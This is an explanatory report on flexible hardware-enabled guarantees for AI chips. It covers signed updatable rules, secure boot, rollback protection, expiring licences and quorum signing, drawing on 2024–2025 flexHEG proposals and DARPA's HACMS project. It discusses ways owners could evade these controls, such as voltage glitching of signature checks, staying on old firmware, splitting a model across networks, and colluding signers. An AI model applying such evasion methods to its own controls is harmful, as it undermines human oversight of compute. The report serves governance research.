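# AI chips with a small fixed enforcement core and updatable rules

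## Rules fixed in silicon, rules in firmware, and the mix of the two

An AI accelerator is a chip for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the most familiar kind. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed governing AI through these chips. Hardware next to or inside the accelerator would check a computation against a rule, then block it or report it. Some of the proposals fix a small enforcement mechanism permanently in the hardware and put the rules in signed software that an authorised party can replace later. The best known of these are the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) designs of 2024 and 2025.

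In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give two reasons for enforcing rules through the chip: developers of the most advanced models need very large numbers of accelerators, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. Within one country, a regulator could perhaps rely on cloud providers to verify how their customers use the chips. Rival states may have no intermediary they would all trust with such detailed information, and a mechanism in the chip might serve instead.

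One possible rule is that no training run may use more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to reach that limit alone, but 10,000 such chips together would reach it in about 116 days. One chip's count therefore reveals little about the whole run, so the chips have to share their counts. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sketches a way to do this. A security processor beside each accelerator attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it, and later processors add their own work to the sum. If a step would push the total past the limit, the processor withholds permission for that step. Where in the chip to put the limit and the counting method is still an open question, and the answer depends on which parts of the chip anyone can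 still alter after it leaves the factory.

### What can change after manufacture

A chip's circuits cannot be changed after manufacture, and neither can its boot ROM, a short read-only program that runs first whenever the chip starts. One-time fuses are slightly more flexible. The manufacturer can set each fuse once, but nobody can reset it. Fuses suit values that differ from chip to chip. Every Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU has its own private key burned into fuses during production, according to Edgeless Systems, which sells security software for such chips. Caliptra, an open-source security block that chip designers can build into their products, also uses fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists fuse values and a certificate of the device's identity as the two things a manufacturer must supply before a device is fully operational.

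Firmware is low-level code that runs on a chip's own processors. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that firmware is permanent on many electronic devices, and that owners may rarely or never update it. Accelerator firmware can be updated, and Nvidia issues new versions for its GPUs. Several components of one accelerator typically run their own firmware. Drivers and training code run above the firmware, and the machine's owner can rewrite them at will. An operation limit at that level would work only if the owner chose to leave it in place, so the serious candidates are silicon and firmware.

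### Signatures, secure boot, rollback protection and attestation

Firmware can carry a rule only if the owner cannot edit it undetected, and digital signatures make such edits detectable. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes when any bit of the file changes, and then uses the private key to produce a signature over that hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. If an owner edits the firmware to set the limit to 10^27, the signature no longer matches.

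Secure boot verifies firmware at every start. On Nvidia's H100, according to ksayid's *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a component on the motherboard and the boot ROM of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor both verify that processor's firmware before it runs. The processor then verifies the next controller's firmware. The Linux kernel's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* lists a hash, a public key and a signature as the material for one such check. The chip also has to hold the right public key, or a fingerprint of it, where nobody can rewrite it. Otherwise an attacker could replace the firmware and the key together.

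Chips also need rollback protection because a signature does not expire by itself. Suppose firmware version 12 sets the limit at 10^26 operations and version 13 lowers it to 10^25. Version 12 still has a valid signature, so an owner who dislikes the new limit could reinstall it. A chip with rollback protection keeps a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number. Nvidia's customers already face a similar restriction. The company's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its Secure AI features that once they install version 1.8.0 or later of one firmware package, they may be unable to return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

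Attestation lets a remote party check what a chip is running. Nvidia defines it as the cryptographic verification of claims about hardware and software. According to Edgeless Systems, the H100 hashes its firmware during boot and signs the result with the private key in its fuses, and a certificate from Nvidia ties that key to a genuine chip. An inspector could use this to learn that an accelerator runs version 13 and so has the lower limit. Attestation does not block anything, however, and the hash does not show whether version 13 counts operations correctly. Somebody has to examine the code to find that out, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be harder on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated processor with an open design.

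### The drawbacks of each approach

If the designer wires the limit of 10^26 operations into the circuits, no one can lift it with a key, and owners cannot avoid it by skipping an update. The drawback is that the limit cannot be updated later.

1. Nobody can correct a rule in silicon. Developers may learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, and then the limit is too loose; or harmless commercial runs may grow past it, and then it is too strict. The counting method can age too, for example if developers adopt number formats that the counter does not handle. Petrie and colleagues, in their 2024 report, treat this as a standing problem of technology governance, since few people can predict which rules a technology will need. Policy shifts as well. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how the US Bureau of Industry and Security formalised,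 on 13 January 2026, the decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Had those chips carried a hard-wired block on use in China, the block would have outlived the policy behind it.

2. A rule in silicon takes years to reach the installed stock. The chip's manufacturer has to take part, each type of accelerator needs its own redesign, and chips already in data centres stay as they are. Petrie and Aarne put the wait at 3.7 to 7.9 years before chips with new integrated hardware displace the older ones in frontier development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) contains the same expectation, that accelerators without governance features will keep running for a substantial transition period. The delay also recurs. If a regulator wants 10^25 instead of 10^26, the new number needs a new generation of chips, and until that generation dominates, developers can do their largest runs on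 the old one.

Firmware does much better on both counts, because a new limit is a file that can be sent to chips customers already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The licence is a signed permission with an expiry date, which the chip can check without a network connection. Existing chips with fairly common security features could support the scheme within a year. But a rule in firmware has weaknesses that a rule in circuits does not.

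3. Whoever holds the signing key can alter the rule. With secure boot as it exists today, that is normally the manufacturer. The holder could raise the limit for a favoured customer, delete the counter, or add restrictions to which the chip's owner never agreed. A thief with a copy of the key could do the same. Moving the rule from firmware into a licence only moves the problem, because then the licence key matters most: in *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in use, the licence signing key is "the locus of governance authority".

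4. An owner can leave the firmware alone. Rollback protection prevents a return from version 13 to version 12, but it does nothing about a chip that never left version 12. An accelerator in a closed network could go on accepting runs of 10^26 operations long after the regulator had cut the limit. Expiring licences are the usual answer. A softer variant appears in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, where a chip that misses its check-in loses some capabilities and keeps operating otherwise. Either way, the requirement to hold a licence or to check in must already be in the chip. If it arrives as a firmware update, it reaches only the owners who install that update, or whose suppliers installed it before the sale.

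5. The rule is only as strong as the signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe the commonest physical attack on secure boot. The attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the precise moment when the signature check runs. On a chip without protection against such glitches, the check can wrongly succeed, and the chip starts with firmware that nobody signed. Makers know the problem: NVIDIA counts countermeasures against fault injection, the family of attacks to which voltage glitches belong, among the features it had added by its Ampere generation, the one before the H100. Still, the designers of one firmware off-switch concede in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that firmware mechanisms could fall to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure. For future chips they propose thousands of separate security blocks, each of which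 checks for authorisation.

### The mix

A hybrid design divides the parts between a fixed core and a replaceable rule set. The limit of 10^26 operations and the program that counts them go into the rule set. The core holds what should outlast any particular rule: the boot code, the signature check, the keys or procedure that determine who may issue new rules, perhaps a requirement that the rules be recent, and a means of shutting the chip down if somebody breaks into it. To lower the limit, a regulator issues a new rule set. If an owner ignores it, the chip stops working when the old one expires.

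The hybrid differs from ordinary firmware only in degree, since ordinary firmware already depends on a boot ROM and a key that nobody can change. The hybrid's fixed part has to do more, and it is designed on the assumption that the chip's owner, and possibly its manufacturer, might want to get around it. The trusted part, meaning everything that must work correctly for the rule to hold, is larger than the fixed core. If the replaceable counting program misses half of the operations, the limit fails even though every circuit in the core behaves as designed. A design with a tiny core may therefore still have a great deal that can go wrong.

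### The proposals, 2024 to 2025

The idea took its present form in little more than a year. On 8 January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report starts from the weakness of US export controls, which smugglers were already evading, and examines whether new export rules could reach chips as a software update backed by secure hardware. Its example design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module blocks the chip unless the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. The design therefore aimed to address Drawback 4 from the start, because users must install the patched version when somebody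 finds a vulnerability.

Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that much of the necessary technology was already on the market. Their examples are the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres, and the security modules that some video games use against cheating. They argued that commercial products still lack resistance to a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. They proposed starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident (so that tampering leaves a visible trace), and finally working towards chips that withstand tampering altogether. They also argued that a government could mandate the security features first and start using them later, once the rules were settled. But in their scheme the manufacturer or a regulator renews the licence, so drawback 3 largely remains.

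RAND, an American research institute, followed on 18 January with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that might exempt products from two US export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, so that a chip with built-in limits might be exported more freely. According to RAND's abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper sets out the export-control aims that such mechanisms could support, analyses the threats and attacks they would face, and describes protective measures. It discusses two mechanisms, offline licensing and the "fixed set". The fixed set would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, which makes it hard to assemble a large cluster.

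In August 2024 a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, cited both January reports and introduced the flexHEG name. It required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the chip usable, even with sophisticated physical tampering, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules "without retooling the hardware". The first item on its list of possible rules is a cap on the number of operations in a training run. The longer interim report by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple, dated 23 August 2024, shifted the emphasis from US export controls to agreements between states, in which a quorum of parties, rather than one company or government, would sign each update.

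The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, commissioned the fullest statement of the flexHEG concept, published in three parts in April 2025. In the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) credit Dalrymple with the original concept and widen the definition of a flexHEG to include devices that only verify claims and enforce nothing on the chip. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options* covers the engineering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers what states might do with the devices.

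## The first flexHEG proposal: a core that also limits future rules

David Dalrymple's original version of the flexHEG has stricter requirements than the widened definition of April 2025. The fixed core of a plain hybrid design determines who may issue new rules, and the core in his version also limits which rules they can ever issue. Dalrymple, then at ARIA, co-wrote the 2024 interim report, and he set out his own requirements most fully in a short talk on 8 February 2025. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) treats the term as a specification, so any device that meets a list of requirements counts, however it is built.

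### Guarantees for the owner, control for the authority

The requirements use three standard terms from information security. Confidentiality means nobody else can read your data, integrity means nobody can tamper with it, and availability means nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation. Dalrymple promises the owner confidentiality and integrity but gives the governing authority control over availability.

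The owner's guarantees have to survive every later update. No authority may use the device to covertly watch what the owner computes, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". Dalrymple contrasts this with the Intel Management Engine, an auxiliary processor on many Intel chips that runs closed code. He also wants every core function to work on a machine that sends nothing out, either because it has no network connection or because it sits behind a data diode, which physically lets data flow in only one direction. Even a location check could work this way. Satellites would broadcast signals with a cryptographic proof of origin, the operator would receive them with an antenna and feed them in through the diode, and the chip would confirm its position without transmitting anything. He wants this partly for privacy, but also because some future AI systems may be so dangerous that their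 keepers want no outgoing channel at all, and a security mechanism that needed one would itself create a security gap.

The authority must be able to block computations whatever the owner does, even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner. Dalrymple accepts that anyone can crush a chip or slice it open, and asks only that this leave the chip useless, with no data to extract. The authority may restrict a chip only under policies that it has disclosed. A rule set could include some confidential material, such as the test data for a security evaluation, but there must be no secret way to shut down somebody's work.

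This division is possible because a chip can enforce a rule without revealing to outsiders what its owner is training. For example, it can count operations and block the step that would take the total past 10^26. The authority needs to know that all such chips enforce the rule, but it doesn't need to know anything about a particular run.

Control over availability can still give the authority access to confidential data. Suppose it publishes a rule under which chips run only if the owner submits a full log of last week's computations. The rule is public, so it passes the disclosure test. The data diode would not stop this, because the owner would submit the log directly. In an appendix to their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues say the original vision was to prevent this by having the rule set restrict future rule sets, so that nobody could later add a duty to report to the authorities.

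### Fast updates and permanent limits

Dalrymple wants the authority to be able to replace the rules "maybe" every ten minutes, so that the mechanism can also serve as an emergency response to an AI catastrophe. A shorter interval also reduces how much computation an owner can do under outdated rules. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example together perform 10^19 operations a second. If a regulator cut the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 operations the day after the owner renewed a three-month licence, the chips could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations before the licence ran out, nearly eight times the new limit. In ten minutes they could perform only 6 × 10^21, less than a thousandth of the limit. Dalrymple does not say in the talk what a chip should do when a broadcast fails to arrive. If it kept running under the old rules, an owner could avoid new ones by unplugging the antenna.

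The rules for changing the rules can also change. One government, or a few, could start the scheme and later hand it to a wider group without manufacturing new chips. This requires the device to have what Dalrymple calls "a quorum to change the quorum". For example, a regulator that signs the first updates alone could give up sole control by signing an update that makes the chips accept only rule sets signed by five of seven named states.

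The proposal's distinctive requirement is that an update can permanently shrink the range of later ones. An ordinary update picks a new rule set from those the device still accepts. A narrowing update also removes some rule sets from that range, and no later update can restore them, even if every signer agrees. The purpose is to make commitments credible. A government might, for example, permanently rule out any restriction on running models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. States and companies that join later would then not have to trust the intentions of that government or its successors.

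Ten-minute updates make this protection more important. Owners have only ten minutes to read a new rule, so public scrutiny comes after the fact, and only the core can stop a bad rule before it takes effect. But deciding whether a program belongs to *S* is much harder than counting valid signatures, because the core must judge what the program does. Two months after the talk, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this is most likely infeasible on early devices, partly because notions such as "phoning home" would need formal definitions. Even if the check works, nobody can lift the exemption for models below 10^24 operations if they turn out to be dangerous, so a rule added by an update would be as hard to change as one built into the silicon.

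### The six components

Dalrymple argues that such a device is feasible by breaking it into six smaller problems, which he admits are not all completely solved.

- A security perimeter surrounds the chip, with sensors for every way in which somebody might break through it: thermal, mechanical, kinetic or electrical.
- Noise generators on the perimeter emit ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise, which masks signals that could carry confidential data out through the casing.
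- A self-disabling mechanism makes the processor useless, both for computing and for extracting data, once the sensors detect tampering. Dalrymple suggests many electronic fuses buried between layers of physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences in each chip. The chip needs those keys to decrypt its memory.
- A secure processor (later renamed the guarantee processor) runs the rule set and blocks any code that the rule set has not approved.
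- An update channel brings in signed rule sets from outside. It can be a broadcast that arrives through a data diode.
- An encrypted interconnect links the chips of a cluster, so that their secure processors can check rules about a computation spread over thousands of chips. They can attach a record to each piece of data as it moves, like the receipts described earlier. Or they can verify a plan of the whole computation in advance, after which each processor confirms that its own share matches the plan.

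The last of these has to run at the full speed of the links between chips. Petrie and colleagues estimate in the interim report that, without dedicated circuits, encrypting all this traffic on an H100 would take roughly 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Dalrymple adds that designers should build in the best available accelerator for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, because the chips may still be in use when it becomes necessary.

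### What HACMS does and does not support

A single exploitable bug in the secure processor could cause the owner to lose confidentiality and the authority to lose control. To address this risk in software, Dalrymple cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. He says it showed that people can build software systems completely free of exploitable bugs, so that with enough effort on both sides "the defender just wins".

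DARPA launched the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme in 2012, according to Bellamy (2016), and the work ended in 2017, so Dalrymple's dates of 2013 to 2017 are approximately right. It used formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification requires, and a computer checks the proof. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the tests in *The HACMS program*. All three managed the programme, so they were not neutral judges, but they had hired professional attackers, a "red team", and the test design was severe.

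The red team first had six weeks with the source code and documentation of each vehicle, and it found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its legitimate operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the flight. The researchers then rebuilt the software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. Among other things, they proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that lacked valid credentials or had the wrong format. The red team got another six weeks, again with full access to the code, and failed to break in.

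For the next, harder round, the researchers put the critical code on seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the small part of an operating system that must run with full privileges), and isolated it from a Linux partition running an ordinary camera application. The red team started inside the Linux partition with administrator rights. It destroyed the camera application but could not affect anything else. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the exercise on a Boeing helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the helicopter flew its course safely despite attacks from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. DARPA later let anyone at the DEF CON hacker convention try to hack the quadcopter. Nobody succeeded, according to DARPA's programme manager, quoted in Air Force Magazine's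 *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

These are impressive results, and they count for the flexHEG idea. They fall short of Dalrymple's wording in several ways.

Much of the software was never proved correct. The quadcopter team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines, according to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website. On the helicopter, the networking component was standard C code, and the engineers expected the Linux system to have vulnerabilities. They had contained the bugs in the less critical parts rather than removing them. Dalrymple's next step, moving Nvidia's drivers onto seL4 and verifying them, goes further than HACMS, whose engineers left the camera and WiFi drivers unverified and isolated them. He concedes that it would take a great deal of labour, and hopes that AI will do some of it.

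A proof also holds only under its assumptions. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, in which researchers found bugs in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, listed gaps in the seL4 proofs: kernel initialisation was not yet verified, memory management and caches were modelled only abstractly, and timing channels were not ruled out. A timing channel leaks information through how long an operation takes. That may be a minor worry for a helicopter, but Dalrymple promises owners confidentiality against every future update, and a rule set that could signal through timing would break that promise.

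Correct code does not guarantee a good rule either. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make an aircraft fail. Similarly, Petrie and colleagues describe in the interim report how a developer could split one AI system into several networks that hardly communicate. Each chip would correctly count the operations for its own network, but the system as a whole would still exceed the limit.

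According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the HACMS approach works where the architecture alone can enforce the desired property, for instance that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. Its returns diminish when security depends on the behaviour of large trusted components. By that test, the signature check and the isolation of the secure processor look like good candidates for the approach, but a program that must recognise a dangerous training run among thousands of harmless workloads does not.

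The largest gap is physical. The HACMS threat model gave attackers complete knowledge of the system but no physical access, and it assumed that the hardware was correct. HACMS engineers were protecting a vehicle on behalf of its operator, whereas a flexHEG has to withstand attacks by the owner of the building that houses it. Dalrymple excludes electromagnetic, physical and supply-chain attacks from his claim about software, and calls securing the hardware "less clearly possible". He is still optimistic, arguing from physics that because influences are local, every volume has a surface around it, and signals weaken with distance, engineers should be able to list all the routes by which information could escape and block each one with noise. This argument is a reason to think a solution exists, but it includes no cost estimate and applies more to leaks than to an attacker who cuts into the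 hardware to disable the enforcement.

### The memo, the interim report and the talk

The three early texts appeared within six months of each other and share an outline, but their designs differ in ways that matter for a fixed core.

| | *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (memo, August 2024) | Petrie and colleagues (interim report, August 2024) | Dalrymple (talk, February 2025) |
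|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor | Auxiliary device in a securely assembled chassis | Separate open-source chip, in one enclosure with the accelerator | Isolated block on the accelerator's own die |
| Who approves updates | Several parties jointly | *k* of *n* parties; each update can change the list and the number of votes | A quorum that can replace itself |
| Update interval | Periodic, no figure | Three months as an example, adjustable | About ten minutes |
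| Permanent limit on rules | None | Optional right to return to baseline rules | Irreversible narrowing of future rule sets |

Dalrymple says the secure processor is a separate chip because the original plan was to demonstrate the idea on an existing Nvidia processor. The interim report, which he co-wrote, adds that outsiders can audit a separate open chip more easily than a block inside a closed accelerator, especially if they come from a country with little insight into how the accelerator was designed. One standard chip could also serve several types of accelerator. The drawback is that somebody could intercept accelerators before assembly and use them without any secure processor, unless the manufacturer pairs the two chips cryptographically. Moving the processor onto the accelerator's die would prevent this but make auditing harder again, a problem Dalrymple does not discuss in the talk.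 For rival states, the audit problem seems the more serious of the two, since they have to trust the chip before they agree to anything.

The interim report and the talk also protect owners in different ways. In the interim report, a chip could always return to a permanently approved firmware version with baseline rules, which might restrict only cluster size. The cluster rule builds on RAND's fixed set and keeps the cluster's total computing power below a threshold. An owner who objected to new rules could refuse them and accept a smaller cluster. The core would only have to recognise one approved program, whereas Dalrymple's narrowing requires it to evaluate programs that nobody has written yet. But the cluster limit would be permanent, and Petrie and colleagues note that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. They therefore advise setting the threshold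 conservatively.

None of the three designs has a small trusted part. The memo calls for general-purpose computation on the secure processor, a tamper-resistant clock, and a power source that works when the chip is unplugged. One option is a self-destruct charge that goes off when its circuit loses power, so a dead battery would destroy the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues want the processor design to be as simple as possible, but they accept that the checking program might itself be a large AI model. The secure processor could not run such a model alone, so the accelerator it supervises would have to run it, and the secure processor would recompute a random sample of the steps to catch cheating. In Dalrymple's talk, the accelerator runs another AI system as an adversary that searches for attacks on a newly trained model, and the chip releases the model's weights only if the adversary finds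 none. The decision to release then depends on how good the adversary is, which no proof about the secure processor's code can establish.

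## The 2025 design: agreed signers can replace the rules and the update check

The design in the April 2025 reports drops the permanent limits on later rules that Dalrymple wanted. A group of agreed signers can replace the rules, the list of signers, and the code that checks their signatures. Petrie and colleagues describe the concept in their overview, and Petrie and Aarne work out the update procedure in *Technical Options*.

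### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

The guarantee processor is an auxiliary general-purpose processor, ideally with an open-source design, that sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, and some of the accelerator's internal state. It runs the program that checks whether the rules are followed, such as a counter for a limit of 10^26 operations. It also encrypts and signs outgoing data, so that the guarantee processors in a large cluster can trust one another's receipts. An outsider might then receive a signed statement that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, without learning the exact number.

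The secure enclosure is a casing around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect a break-in, it erases the secrets on both chips, including the key for signing statements, so an intruder can't sign false ones. It can optionally also blow fuses that ruin the accelerator, as in Dalrymple's plan. Petrie and Aarne say this choice depends on the device's purpose. If the chips only report what they have done, it is enough that tampering with many of them would leave traces inspectors could find. If the chips must obey a rule in future, the enclosure has to ruin the accelerator before an intruder can disable the check. Otherwise, an owner who no longer minded being caught could open the casing and keep using the accelerator without the check.

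The two parts work independently, which simplifies the design and lets different parties build them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to build enclosures that the other cannot open. They doubt that the same arrangement would work for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

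Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This separation also gives owners some protection against the signers. A hostile update could stop an accelerator, but it could not blow the fuses, and a later update could start the accelerator again.

Enforcement is optional in this design. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy piece from the Institute for Progress in Washington, describes a guarantee processor that verifies claims and can enforce them if its users want that. Purely cryptographic proofs about a computation would need no new chips, but according to the piece they still take far too much computation to be practical for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of such mechanisms, lists flexHEG among the ways to verify claims and puts renewable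 licences, whose expiry slows or stops the chip, in a separate category. The April 2025 reports combine the two, because a flexHEG that enforces rules needs something like a licence to keep those rules current.

### The design goals that bear on updating

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals. Many concern the daily business of a data centre, such as cooling, standard racks and the speed of the links between chips. The extra hardware also has to be cheap. As a rough guess, they start to call the added cost significant at 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent where regulation requires the device and 20 per cent where it has high-level backing. A handful of the goals matter for updates:

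- **Secure update process.** The device accepts a change to the rules, or to the code that checks them, if and only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have authorised it.
- **General-purpose logic.** The guarantee processor can run any program, because nobody knows yet what the later rules will have to check.
- **Accurate timekeeping.** The device can enforce rules that depend on time, including expiry dates.
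- **Control over the accelerator.** The device can stop the accelerator without damaging it.
- **No backdoors.** The device contains no secret means of surveillance or control, and third parties can verify that it works as expected. Since an update could introduce a backdoor, they have to examine every new version as well as the original.

The goal for the update process determines which changes a device may accept. To make owners install those changes, the device also needs the clock and the ability to stop the accelerator.

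Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning very large data centres for 2025 to 2030, and developers might keep using the hardware for years afterwards on AI systems that nobody had yet designed, which is one reason to want updatable rules. The 2027 date was ambitious, because Petrie and Aarne expected deployment to take two to four years even if the devices proved easy to integrate.

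### How a device counts signatures

Suppose a device has five signers, A to E, and accepts any update that three of them approve. It runs firmware version 12, which sets a limit of 10^26 operations, and the signers want to replace it with version 13, which lowers the limit to 10^25. The assemblers have already put the signers' public keys into the device's guarantee processor. Engineers write version 13, the signers examine it, and each signer who agrees signs the hash of the finished file. Anybody can then pass the file and the signatures to the owners, over a network or on a memory stick.

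Next, the device decides whether to accept the file, using a short program that Petrie and Aarne give as Algorithm 1.

1. Compute the hash of the new firmware file, using the standard hash function SHA-256.
2. Start an empty list of signers who have approved the file.
3. Take a signature from the bundle, together with the name of the supposed signer. If that name is not on the device's own list of authorised signers, skip the signature.
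4. If the device has already counted that signer, skip the signature.
5. Otherwise, check the signature against the hash, using the public key that the device holds for that signer. If it is valid, add the signer to the list of approvals.
6. As soon as the list contains *k* names (here three), accept the update.
7. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

Suppose an owner submits version 13 with five signatures: A's, a copy of A's, one from an outsider F, one that B made for an earlier draft, and C's. The device counts A's signature and skips the copy and F's. B's signature fails because the earlier draft has a different hash. C's signature brings the total to two, so the device rejects the update. Once B signs the final file, the total is three and the device accepts it. Without the check for repeated names, A could have approved the update alone by sending the same signature three times.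 The device compares names, not keys, so someone whose key was listed under two names would count twice. The signers therefore have to examine changes to the list as carefully as changes to the rules.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small changes. A new program might need four signatures out of five, while three might be enough to move the limit to another value between 10^25 and 10^27. A device can easily check that a number is within a range, whereas Dalrymple's narrowing required it to assess programs. However, four signers could change or remove the range by replacing the program that checks it.

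They would also prefer signatures that withstand quantum computers. An attacker with a quantum computer that could calculate the private keys from the public ones could forge every approval, so requiring three signers instead of one would add no protection.

### Why the device also needs rollback protection

Algorithm 1 uses the firmware file, the signatures, the list of authorised signers and the threshold, but no version number or date. If A, B and C once signed version 12 and are still on the list, version 12 passes the test even years after the signers replaced it with version 13. Passing the test means that enough signers approved the file at some time, but not that they still want devices to run it.

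The version number stored for ordinary rollback protection closes this gap, and Petrie and Aarne include it in their specification for the guarantee processor. They also include secure boot, which the device needs because an intruder might replace the stored firmware without going through the update procedure.

### Voluntary updates are enough for reporting but not for enforcement

The simplest way to distribute an update is to publish it and let owners install it when they like. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient if the devices only report on what the accelerators have done, because each signed report also shows which version produced it. Owners cannot hide that they are running an old version, and inspectors can reject its reports, which gives owners a reason to update.

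Voluntary updates are not enough for the devices to enforce the new limit, because an owner who wants to exceed it can stay on version 12.

Aarne and Petrie consider an intermediate solution, in which owners report the version they are running and fear retaliation if they fall behind. They see two problems with it. If chips allow rollbacks, a state could show that it has installed version 13 and then secretly return to version 12. If chips prevent rollbacks, a state could wait until its rivals have updated and for a while be the only one still able to break the new rules. A state might also delay because it suspects the others of planning this. For agreements that require everyone to follow the latest rules, they therefore propose updates that owners cannot avoid.

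### A licence that lapses

Petrie and Aarne's way to force updates is to make the accelerator depend on an operating licence. Besides an expiry date, this licence contains the lowest firmware version that may still run. The chip works only if

*t* < *T* and *v* ≥ *m*,

where *t* is the time on the device's clock, *T* is the expiry date of the licence, *v* is the installed version and *m* is the minimum version in the licence.

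Suppose a chip runs firmware version 12, and its licence is valid from 1 January to 31 March and requires at least version 12. On 1 February the signers release version 13, and all new licences require it from then on. To keep working after March, the chip needs both the new firmware and a new licence. If the owner loads neither, the chip stops at the end of March. If the owner loads a new licence without the new firmware, the chip stops immediately, because version 12 is below the new minimum.

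The owner can still use the old rules until the end of March. A shorter licence reduces this delay, but operators have to renew it more often.

Rollback protection is still necessary even with a minimum version. Suppose the owner installs version 13 on 10 February because an inspector is coming, then tries to go back to version 12 after the visit. The January licence is still valid and permits version 12, so only the stored version number prevents the owner from going back.

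Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the device, and could block a "stop" message that the authority sends to chips that break the rules or fall behind. A chip with an expiring licence stops when it receives nothing, so blocking messages only makes it stop sooner. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* compares this to a deadman's switch, the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. The circuits it proposes allow essential operations only after a recent authorisation, and their allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so the owner gains nothing by restarting it.

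The disadvantage is that chips also stop for innocent reasons, such as a failed licence server or a renewal lost on the way to an isolated data centre. Aarne and Petrie worry most that the signers will fail to agree on the next update, which could lock down every device.

### Firmware with its own expiry date

Aarne and Petrie describe a variant without a separate licence, in which each firmware version has its own expiry date. If the owner has not installed a newer version by then, the device locks down or falls back to a restricted set of baseline rules. The first versions might last only a month, because early firmware is likely to have bugs that need quick fixes. Later versions could last longer, unless AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes. Some fraction of the signers could extend the current version's life, so that a deadlock among them doesn't shut everything down.

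These extensions create a loophole if a single signer, or a small group, can grant them. Suppose all five signers approve version 13, and then D secretly signs an extension of version 12 for use in some of its own data centres. The chips there have a valid extension and cannot detect that version 13 exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for extensions, or requiring chips to attest to their version, although D might claim that those chips had been lost in transit. A more ambitious idea is to keep each signer's private key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number everything it signs and could not approve two conflicting versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

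A separate licence has a similar weakness, because the issuer could keep setting the minimum version to 12 in licences for favoured customers. An honest issuer would find it hard to prove that it had not done this. Petrie and Aarne make the same point about updates. A signature proves that somebody signed, but proving that somebody did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that contains the private key.

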